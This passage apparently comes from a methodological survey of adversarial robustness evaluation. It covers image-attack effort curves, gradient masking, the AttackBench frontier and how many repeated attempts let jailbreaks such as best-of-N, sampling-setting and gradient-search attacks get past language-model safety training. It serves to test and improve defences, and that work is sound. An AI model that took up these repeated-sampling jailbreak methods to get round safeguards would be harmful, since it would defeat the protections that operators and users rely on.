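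The unit on the axis also matters, because attacks differ in how much computation each step takes. One PGD iteration takes one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradient. NES, a black-box attack that Dong and colleagues used, estimates the gradient by querying the model at points on both sides of the image along 100 random directions. Each step therefore takes 200 queries, and 20,000 queries allow about 100 steps.

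### Falling, flat and late-dropping curves

Suppose an evaluator attacks three defences at the same ε and gets these accuracies:

| Iterations | Falling | Flat | Late drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 58% | 71% |
| 100 | 63% | 51% | 70% |
| 200 | 59% | 51% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 51% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 51% | 22% |

At 200 iterations, the late-dropping defence looks the best and the flat one the worst. At 10,000 iterations the order has reversed completely.

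If accuracy is still falling at the end of the curve, the attack hasn't converged, and the last point is too high by an unknown amount. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports such a curve for a randomized CIFAR-10 defence. Accuracy kept falling as PGD got more iterations, from 86.81% on clean images to 76.10% at 100 iterations. The paper takes the steady fall as a good sign, because the attack was still finding adversarial examples. That is fair, but Carlini and colleagues say that the curve should eventually level off and that evaluators should add iterations until it does. By that standard the measurement is incomplete, and the paper accepts that stronger attacks may lower the figure.

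Evaluators hope to see accuracy level off as iterations increase, since this means that extra iterations have stopped helping the attack. A weak model's curve levels off too, so a flat curve doesn't show that a model is robust. *SHIELD* (2025) compared a defence with a more vulnerable baseline under up to 200 PGD steps. Both models lost accuracy in the first 10 to 25 steps and then held steady, which the paper describes as resilience to stronger attacks. Since both curves level off, the useful comparison is between the accuracies at which they do so.

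The late drop is the most dangerous shape because the usual check misses it. In the example, doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 doesn't change the accuracy, so an evaluator who follows the doubling rule would stop there and report 70% accuracy. Carlini and colleagues say only that a number of iterations that passes this check is "probably sufficient". Running the attack for ten or a hundred times as many iterations on a few dozen images is an extra precaution that takes little compute.

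### Why a plateau is not proof of robustness

A plateau in accuracy shows that one attack, with particular settings, has stopped finding new adversarial examples. There may be none left within the attack budget, or the attack may be stuck.

Poor settings can weaken an attack even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examined a case on cybersecurity classifiers where PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), although an iterative attack should never do worse than a one-step attack like FGSM. The paper tried five step sizes with ten steps each, and the conventional size of 0.01, which had produced this result, was the weakest.

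The attack can also get stuck because of gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a model might round every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded image the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The effort curve then stays flat at or near clean accuracy from the first iteration, even though larger changes may still fool the model easily.

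Black-box attacks can fail in a similar way. Dong and colleagues tested RSE, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions. They attacked it with NES and with BIM, a white-box attack that is nearly identical to PGD. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 model | Under NES (black-box) | Under BIM (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| RSE | 79.7% | 23.5% |
| TRADES | 66.7% | 56.8% |
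| Standard adversarial training | 65.5% | 48.3% |
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RSE's clean accuracy is 86.1%, so the NES attack lowered it by only about six points. RSE would be the most robust of the eight models compared if judged by NES alone, but it ranks fourth under BIM. Dong and colleagues think the model's random predictions made NES's gradient estimates useless. Their white-box attack avoided the problem by averaging the gradient over the randomness.

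Attacks designed for a particular defence have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong under standard attacks. An evaluator who sees accuracy plateau therefore needs evidence from a different kind of attack rather than more steps of the same one. *MemLoss* (2025) found that extra PGD steps and restarts barely lowered a model's accuracy and concluded that the model was free of gradient masking. This may be right, but gradient masking would produce the same flat curve. The paper's AutoAttack results are better evidence because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

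The effect of extra iterations can depend on the attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) varied the iterations of two attacks on models for tabular data, a gradient attack and a search attack that needs no gradients. For conventional models, extra iterations of the gradient attack had little effect, but extra iterations of the search attack mattered, mainly on one dataset of web addresses and for models built from decision trees, to which gradient attacks don't apply.

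Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks for a stuck attack. Gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, so if they do better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because a gradient-free attack can do worse on average but still break images that the gradient-based one does not. If the defence is randomized, the evaluator should fix the randomness and confirm that the attack then succeeds. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

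These checks can miss problems too. The randomized defence that fell to 76.10% accuracy under PGD kept 81.81% under the Square Attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* cites this as the expected order when gradients are informative. But Carlini and colleagues warn that randomized models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. The Square Attack might have done worse for that reason, so the result is weak evidence about whether the gradients are masked.

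### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best known

An effort curve shows when an attack stops improving but not how far it falls short of the best possible result. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by comparing every attack with the best result that any attack achieved. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks with at most 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes, which is enough for 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack. A wrapper around the model counted the queries and kept the smallest successful perturbation, because some attack programs return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

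The attack frontier takes, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found. It is the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce. Cinà and colleagues then measure the area under the robustness evaluation curve (AUREC):

AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

Here ρ(ε) is robust accuracy at budget ε, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A stronger attack gives a smaller area under the curve. Each image counts toward robust accuracy only up to its own distance, so the area equals the average distance, with misclassified images counted as 0 and any distance beyond ε₀ counted as ε₀.

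Areas from different models aren't comparable, since a more accurate or more robust model has a larger one under any attack. Scionis and colleagues use the normalised version from AttackBench under the name Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − AUREC of the attack) ÷ (ρ(0) × ε₀ − AUREC of the frontier)

The product ρ(0) × ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds below ε₀. The AOI is therefore 0 for a useless attack and 1 for an attack that matches the frontier on every image. Suppose two attacks find these distances on five images, in units of 1/255:

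| Image | Attack P | Attack Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (misclassified without an attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| AUREC | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 12, so the useless attack would have an area of 9.6. P scores (9.6 − 6.4) ÷ (9.6 − 5.8), or 84%. Q scores 95%, with its distance of 14 on the last image counted as 12. Running both attacks and keeping the better result for each image gives 100%.

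None of the implementations that Cinà and colleagues tested reached 100% on average across models. They also found that the software can matter as much as the attack. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for one attack scored 90.9%, while a version in a popular library scored 26%. The library version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller budgets.

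### Dividing the queries between attacks

If different attacks win on different images, an evaluator should run several, and then has to decide how many queries each one gets. Scionis and colleagues make this decision in four steps:

1. They assemble a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, each used under the norms it supports. They add variants that start from random points and variants that aim at each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
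2. They run every attack for up to 1,000 queries per image on 17 training models and record the smallest distance found so far after every 10 queries.
3. They compute the frontier for each model and norm, which lets them score any division of queries by its average AOI.
4. They start with no queries assigned and repeatedly choose the increase that raises the average AOI most per added query. They stop when the total runs out or nothing improves the score.

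The gain in the last step is the rise in average AOI divided by the number of added queries. For example, giving one attack 400 queries might raise the average by 8 points, while giving a second attack 100 queries might raise it by 3. The procedure would choose the second, which gains 0.03 points per query against 0.02 for the first. This method is called greedy because it chooses the best immediate gain. It doesn't guarantee the best division of queries overall, but there are too many possible divisions to check them all.

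The procedure produces sets of attacks at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop at 4,000 and later resume the same run. Under ℓ∞, restarts from random points use 8,700 of the 12,000 queries. Under ℓ1, one attack gets only 100 queries for its main run at every budget because it gains little from more.

Scionis and colleagues then tested the sets on 13 held-out models that had played no part in dividing the queries. The average AOI rose with the number of queries under each norm:

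| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% |
| ℓ2 | 98.83% | 99.56% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.29% | 99.57% |

The scores on the training and held-out models differed by at most 0.4 points, so the division of queries wasn't overfitted to the training models. ℓ∞ attacks have the least room to improve, probably because researchers have worked on them the most.

### The comparison with AutoAttack

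At 12,000 queries, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack's AOI on all 13 held-out models under ℓ1, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead on one CIFAR-10 model and two ImageNet models, by 0.03 to 0.18 points.

AutoAttack returns a single accuracy at a single ε, so Scionis and colleagues had to approximate its curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines. These lines lie above the true curve wherever it is convex, which would make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. The effect is probably small, but many of the gaps under ℓ∞ are small too.

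Comparing accuracy at the usual budgets does not require the reconstruction, and it favours AutoAttack, which was built for that task. Under ℓ2, the new sets still matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set. AutoAttack overstated that model's robustness, because both figures come from the same 1,000 images and each extra success is an adversarial example.

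Under ℓ∞, however, the new sets matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average. An evaluator who needs only the ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

The case for switching from AutoAttack depends more on what the queries measure than on how many there are. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has broken it, so its query count varies. On the held-out models it used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, always fewer than the 12,000-query set. But on one of the strongest CIFAR-10 defences, AutoAttack used 6,687 queries to measure 67.8% accuracy at a single ℓ∞ budget, while the 4,000-query set measured 67.9% at that budget and also produced the rest of the curve. Query counts are a fair measure of compute within one model, but a query to a larger model takes more.

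### Rejecting a weak candidate early

More queries can lower a measured curve but never raise it, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save compute. Suppose a developer has tested an established defence with 12,000 queries and wants to know whether a new candidate is better. The developer first attacks the candidate with 4,000 queries, using the same images and norm. If the candidate's curve is already below the established one at every ε, the developer can reject the candidate without running the other 8,000 queries.

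Their example compares two CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ∞. The candidate had 36.0% accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, and the established defence had 66.7% after 12,000. The candidate's curve was lower at every budget, so a third of the queries were enough to reject it.

The rule works in one direction only. A candidate whose curve is higher after 4,000 queries may still fall below the established one later, so the developer has to continue. The developer also has to continue if the curves cross or lie close together. Scionis and colleagues suggest comparing AUREC as another shortcut, but they warn that the area averages over all budgets and doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations.

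The rejection is also provisional. Both measured curves are upper bounds, and the established defence's true curve could lie far below its measured one. An attack from outside the pool might break the established defence without affecting the candidate. The rule establishes only that running every attack in the pool would not change the order of the two defences.

A rejection also holds only for the norm tested. The rejected candidate was trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. Under ℓ1 at the customary budget of 12, it keeps 40.3% accuracy, while the defence that beat it keeps 7.8%. A developer concerned about several kinds of perturbation would have been wrong to discard it.

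### Limits of the frontier

How close the frontier is to the true curve depends on the attacks in the pool. An AOI of 99% means that an attack comes close to the best of the attacks tested, but it doesn't measure the distance to the true curve. Adding a stronger attack would lower the frontier and reduce the scores of the existing ones. Building the frontier also takes a lot of one-time compute that the query limits don't count, because someone has to run every attack in the pool on all the reference models.

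Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so it can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients. If every attack in the pool stalls on such a defence, the frontier is too high, each attack's score looks good, and results plateau as queries increase. They point out that black-box attacks could be added, since the method needs only a distance for each image, but evaluators would first have to agree on how to count white-box and black-box queries together.

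## How success accumulates over repeated attempts

A sampled language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the natural curve to report is ASR@K, the share of goals the attacker achieves at least once within K attempts.

### Why a model refuses and then complies

A setting called temperature controls how strongly a language model's random draws favour the most likely next piece of text. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely piece, and at temperature 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. Safety training makes refusals much more likely but can leave a small probability of a harmful answer, so a model may refuse a request 50 times and comply on the 51st.

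Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that received more than one label across five answers rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some variation remains at temperature 0 because graphics processors round slightly differently from run to run and the judge sometimes labels identical answers differently.

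Larsen also calculated how many tries an attacker would need before the first full compliance, and found a median of two. That figure covers only the 454 combinations of request and model that produced a full compliance at least once in the 20 answers. The other 87% produced none, so the median describes the easy requests.

Harmful requests that fail on a single attempt can still succeed when repeated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2-7B, an older model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods counted any successes. With 100 answers per request at the same temperature, a judge model counted at least one success for half of the requests, and a cruder check for refusal phrases counted at least one for every request.

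### The curve for one goal

Suppose each attempt on a goal succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

ASR@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
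| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The chance of at least one success at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, K. Growth then slows because more and more of the extra successes fall on runs that had already succeeded. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, the overall chance depends almost entirely on the product of K and p. A developer who cuts p to a tenth therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. This helps a lot if attempts are expensive or the operator limits them, but very little if the attacker can automate them.

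### The same average and a different curve

A test that makes one attempt per goal estimates the average of p across the goals, but that average does not determine the rest of the curve. Suppose two models both have an average of 1%. Against the first, p = 0.01 for every goal. Against the second, attempts always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never succeed on the others. After 100 attempts per goal, ASR is about 63% for the first model and still 1% for the second.

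These two models are the extremes. When p averages 1%, ASR@K lies between 1% and 1 − 0.99^K, and where it falls in that range depends on how p is spread across goals. Repeated successes on the same goal don't raise ASR@K, so a model whose failures are concentrated on a few goals has a flatter curve.

The results of repeated attempts differ widely between real goals. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B fully complied with 46% of attempts on requests about copyrighted text, while its answers to requests about self-harm hardly varied. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) ranked goals by the number of attempts each one took and found broadly similar rankings across models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs.

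### Letting p vary by a Beta distribution

To turn this spread into a formula, researchers usually assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) ÷ B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average of p is α/(α + β). A smaller α puts more goals very close to p = 0, where the attacker needs a huge number of attempts.

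A goal with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of goals that remain unbroken:

unbroken share = ∫ (1 − p)^N × p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) dp ÷ B(α, β), from p = 0 to 1

The two powers of (1 − p) combine into (1 − p)^(β+N−1). The integral then has the same form as the one that defines B, with β + N in place of β, so

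ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β)

For large N, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts is close to a constant times N^(−α), so making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by about 10^(−α). Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about nine-tenths of the remaining goals when α = 1, but only about a fifth when α = 0.1.

All four distributions below have the same average p of 1%.

| Distribution of p | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
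|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal at 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% | 50.2% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At ten attempts the first three rows are within three percentage points of each other, so a short test would barely separate them. At 1,000 attempts they range from 37% to 100%.

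### The best-of-N power law

Researchers observed the slow decline in robustness over repeated attempts before they could explain it. Hughes and colleagues tested an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of 159 requests when each was asked once in its original wording. The attack got harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 attempts each and 78% within 10,000.

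"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" reports that for many models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts lay close to a power law, −log(ASR) = a × N^(−b), with a and b fitted for each model. Fits to the first 1,000 attempts predicted ASR at 10,000 attempts for text, and at 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high.

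The power law was puzzling because, at a fixed p, the chance of continued failure on a goal shrinks by the same factor with every attempt, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this fast decline for individual goals in the best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The average failure rate falls more slowly because the easy goals break early and leave the hard ones. They also proved that a power law with exponent b appears only if the density of p across goals behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, as it does for a Beta distribution with α = b.

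Their result also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law. The attack broke every goal on that model within the attempts available, so no group of nearly unbreakable goals slowed the average decline.

Fitting a straight line to the early part of such a curve is a poor way to predict the rest. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the fitted points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. A power law also holds only at large N, so a short run may follow a different slope. Kazdan and colleagues instead fitted a Beta distribution directly to the success counts. They also gave more attempts to the hardest goals, since those determine the end of the curve.

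### SABER

SABER, short for scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk, uses a similar fit and adds a simple formula for large N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe three stages, in which n is the number of attempts the evaluator makes on each goal and N is the larger number to predict:

1. **Collect.** The evaluator attacks each goal n times and counts the successes, k. Every attempt generates a new attack prompt, a new answer and a new verdict from the judge.
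2. **Fit.** The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Under the Beta model, the chance of k successes in n attempts is proportional to B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β), and the fit maximises the product of these chances over all goals.
3. **Extrapolate.** The evaluator starts from the measured ASR@n and shrinks the unbroken share by the power law: 1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

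If 80% of goals are broken within 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.37, the predicted unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.1^0.37, or 8.5%, which gives a predicted ASR of 91.5%. Because this calculation starts from the measured value, it doesn't need β and is less sensitive to errors in the Beta shape at small N.

Stage 2 uses the counts because k/n is a bad estimate of a small p. If a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, its observed rate is zero, and substituting that for p in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives zero for every N, as if the attack could never succeed. The Beta fit accounts for the fact that a goal with a small positive p can have no successes in 100 attempts, and it uses data from the other goals to help estimate that p.

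ASR@N can be calculated without fitting a distribution when N is no larger than n, the number of attempts made on each goal. If 2 of 100 attempts on a goal succeeded, the chance that a random 10 of them include at least one success is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%. Averaging this probability over all goals gives ASR@10.

#### Measured errors

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 goals as Hughes and colleagues. They combined three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges into 12 settings. In each setting, they made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true curve, then used SABER to predict ASR@1000 from a random 100 of them. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the calculation from raw rates.

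The average error is low partly because the true ASR@1000 was above 98% in five of the 12 settings, where any method that predicts a curve approaching 100% will do well. The largest error came from randomly altered text against GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%. SABER therefore predicted about one and a half times as many unbroken goals as the real attack left.

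SABER's predictions were too low in nine settings and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate but have no correction for it yet. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast because it makes the model look harder to break than it is.

The method needs few attempts per goal. Raising n from 50 to 200 cut the average error at 1,000 attempts from 2.3 points to 1.3. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 goals. That split isn't possible on benchmarks with only 159 goals, so extra compute has to go into more attempts per goal.

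#### Attacks that swap places

Feng and colleagues compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack prompts, with the random text changes used in best-of-N. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR against GPT-4.1-mini after one attempt, but by 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it. At 1,000 attempts, the random changes had an ASR of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

The fitted distributions show why. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44. Because both are below 1, the distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the attack works nearly every time on some goals and almost never on others. For the random changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14, which implies a lower average p (about 15%, against 27% for ADV-LLM) but fewer goals with p close to zero. The two attacks differ in the same way as the two models with the same average, though less sharply, and neither attack is better at every number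 of attempts.

The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen ASR. For the random changes against Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484. When α is small, ASR rises slowly and the attacker needs many attempts. One sentence in their paper states this relationship backwards, but the formula is correct.

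### Attempts that are not independent

The formulas assume that attempts on a goal are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attackers who learn from earlier answers and adjust the next prompt. Such attackers may succeed much faster than the formulas predict. If the operator blocks accounts after several suspicious requests, success accumulates more slowly than predicted.

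Sending one prompt many times can give a different success rate from trying many new prompts. Suppose that one altered prompt in a hundred always works on a goal and the others never do. An attacker who tries 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of success, while an attacker who sends one prompt 100 times has a 1% chance. Real prompts fall between always working and never working. When Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked once and sent them again at temperature 1, they worked about 30% of the time.

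In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how attack success rate (ASR) depends on the number of altered prompts and the number of answers to each. Extra answers raise ASR as much as extra prompts only while there are few answers per prompt. Biroli estimates that the gains from extra answers start to diminish at roughly 2 to 15 answers per prompt, depending on which of four safety-trained models is attacked.

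A fixed prompt at temperature 0 may produce the same answer every time, in which case 100 attempts are equivalent to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct answers for each goal, dividing by the number of attempts, and reporting the median across goals. In its main experiments, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A high ratio means that few answers are exact duplicates, but it doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, because different wordings of the same refusal count as distinct.

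### Goals that never break

Under the Beta model, every goal has a nonzero chance p of success on each attempt, so ASR approaches 100% as N grows. But if a filter blocks every harmful answer to a request, p is zero and more attempts won't help. Feng and colleagues add a fraction π of unbreakable goals to their model, so the curve levels off at 1 − π.

π is difficult to estimate because a goal with no successes in 100 attempts could have a p of zero or of almost 3%. At a p of 3%, 100 attempts in a row all fail about 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed at a p of 3%, while none would at a p of zero.

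In the SABER example, 20% of goals were unbroken after 100 attempts. If every goal is breakable and α = 0.37, the formula predicts an ASR of 99.3% after a million attempts. If half of those unbroken goals are impossible to break, ASR can never exceed 90%. A hundred attempts per goal can't show which assumption is right, and longer runs may not either, since up to 43 of 400 goals remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts under the stricter of Biroli's judging rules.

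### Too little data near zero

The high-budget end of the curve depends on the hardest goals, which the evaluator knows least about. In 100 attempts, a goal with p = 0.001 produces no success 90% of the time, and a goal with p = 0.0001 produces none 99% of the time. The two usually look the same in the data, but over 1,000 attempts the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding on the first and a 10% chance on the second. Extrapolating with the fitted α relies on the assumption that the distribution of p keeps its Beta shape down to zero.

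The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 settings. This is modest support, because the test mostly reflects goals with ordinary success rates and has little power to detect a wrong shape near zero.

Biroli argues instead that the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer goals with p extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. Under this model, the exponent of the power law keeps rising with N instead of settling at a fixed α. In tests on small open models, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. A forecast with a fixed exponent would then predict too little success at large N, which may be one reason why SABER tends to underestimate success there.

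Biroli fitted both statistical models on up to 100 altered prompts per goal and predicted up to 10,000. The Beta forecasts missed the share of goals still unbroken by a factor of about 1.7 on one language model and 1.9 on another, while Biroli's missed by about 1.2 on both. Biroli's forecasts were also more accurate with a different judge. But on the first language model the forecasts diverged only after about 300 attempts, when fewer than one goal in 1,000 was still unbroken, so the predicted ASRs were almost identical. Biroli's fit also used 300 answers to each of the 100 prompts, or 30,000 answers per goal. That is three times as many as the attack it predicted, so the fit is more useful as a test of the theory than as a way to forecast with fewer answers. Most of the experiments also added noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an attacker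 using a commercial service cannot do.

### The hardest goal on the list

If even the hardest goal has a per-attempt success probability p well above zero, the share of goals left unbroken eventually falls faster than a power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, showed that this share then falls roughly as N^(−ν) × e^(−μN), where N is the number of attempts, ν and μ are constants, and μ is larger when the hardest goal is easier to break. For example, if every goal has a p of at least 0.01, at most about 0.004% of goals can be expected to survive 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues observed this faster decline when they used strong attacks on weaker models.

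Biroli attributes at least some such declines to the length of the benchmark. Any finite list contains a hardest goal, and once attacks have succeeded on the others, the curve follows that goal's exponential. When Biroli took smaller subsets of the 400 goals, the exponential decline began earlier. Both explanations can be true of different data, but either way, the far end of a measured curve may describe one or two goals that happened to be on the list.

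Predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond the measured attempts. SABER was tested by extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, and the earlier power law from 1,000 to about 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues note that AI developers may need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond 10,000, where nobody has checked either method. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β apply only to one combination of goals, attack, model and judge, so changing any of these requires a new measurement.

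## Comparing attacks with unequal numbers of attempts

An attack's ASR@K rises with K, so a success rate measured over hundreds of attempts can look far better than one measured over a single attempt, even when the two attacks are equally good. Researchers have published comparisons between many-attempt and single-attempt rates.

### 392 answers against one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines one such comparison, from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as temperature. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for a well-known attack that uses gradients to search for an effective prompt, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

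For their own attack, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model selected the answer that looked most harmful, and a judge model classified it as a success or failure. For the gradient search, they ran 500 optimisation steps and sampled one answer to the final prompt.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a measured success rate of 1% if the evaluator samples one answer per request, and 98% if the evaluator samples 392 and counts any success. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 could therefore come entirely from differences in how many answers were sampled and how successes were counted.

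Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing ASRs from unequal numbers of attempts is conceptually incoherent. An ASR estimates an underlying probability, and comparing two ASRs makes sense only if comparing the two probabilities would. They compare it to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for patients on a new drug and three-year survival for patients on the standard treatment. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but not comparable.

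They suggest giving the gradient search the same number of attempts by taking 392 of its 500 intermediate prompts and counting a request as broken if any of them worked. They don't report the result, so the case study undermines the claim that varying the settings is the better attack but doesn't show that the gradient search is better.

The vocabulary makes these mismatches hard to spot. "Attack success rate" (ASR) usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work, and "Top-1 ASR" has at least two meanings. Some authors count a goal as achieved if any prompt they tried achieved it. Others calculate a separate ASR for each prompt template over all goals and report the highest. If ten templates each work on a different tenth of the goals, the Top-1 ASR is 100% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

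### Asking the same question again

Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 answers per request under each combination of settings. On the 13B model, the chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature.

These two results are consistent because temperature changed how the chances of success were spread over the requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had almost no chance, which helps an attacker who samples repeatedly. Without repeated sampling, the settings helped the attacker little on this model, but on the smaller 7B model the single-answer success rate also rose noticeably with temperature.

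If repetition accounts for so much of an attack's success, a fair baseline has to include it. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal for each jailbreak but only one for the unmodified requests. Their baseline ASR on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and got an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

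The figure of 0.83 is probably too high, for three reasons. First, Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, although they expect the two judges to agree on most answers. Second, some of the 160 requests are not harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Third, a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal settings and tends to produce incoherent text, which a judge can mistake for compliance.

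Nguyen and colleagues got incoherent text even at a temperature of 0.8, when they sent each unmodified request to Llama 2-7B 100 times. A classifier trained on human preferences counted 80% of the requests as broken, but they estimated about 42% from an informal reading by hand, closer to the judge model's 50%. Some answers that passed their check for refusal phrases were gibberish containing words from the request.

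Even 42% is far above the 0% that the same model scored with one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports success in any of K attempts should show that the attack beats simply repeating the request K times. Best-of-N is a harder baseline to beat than plain repetition.

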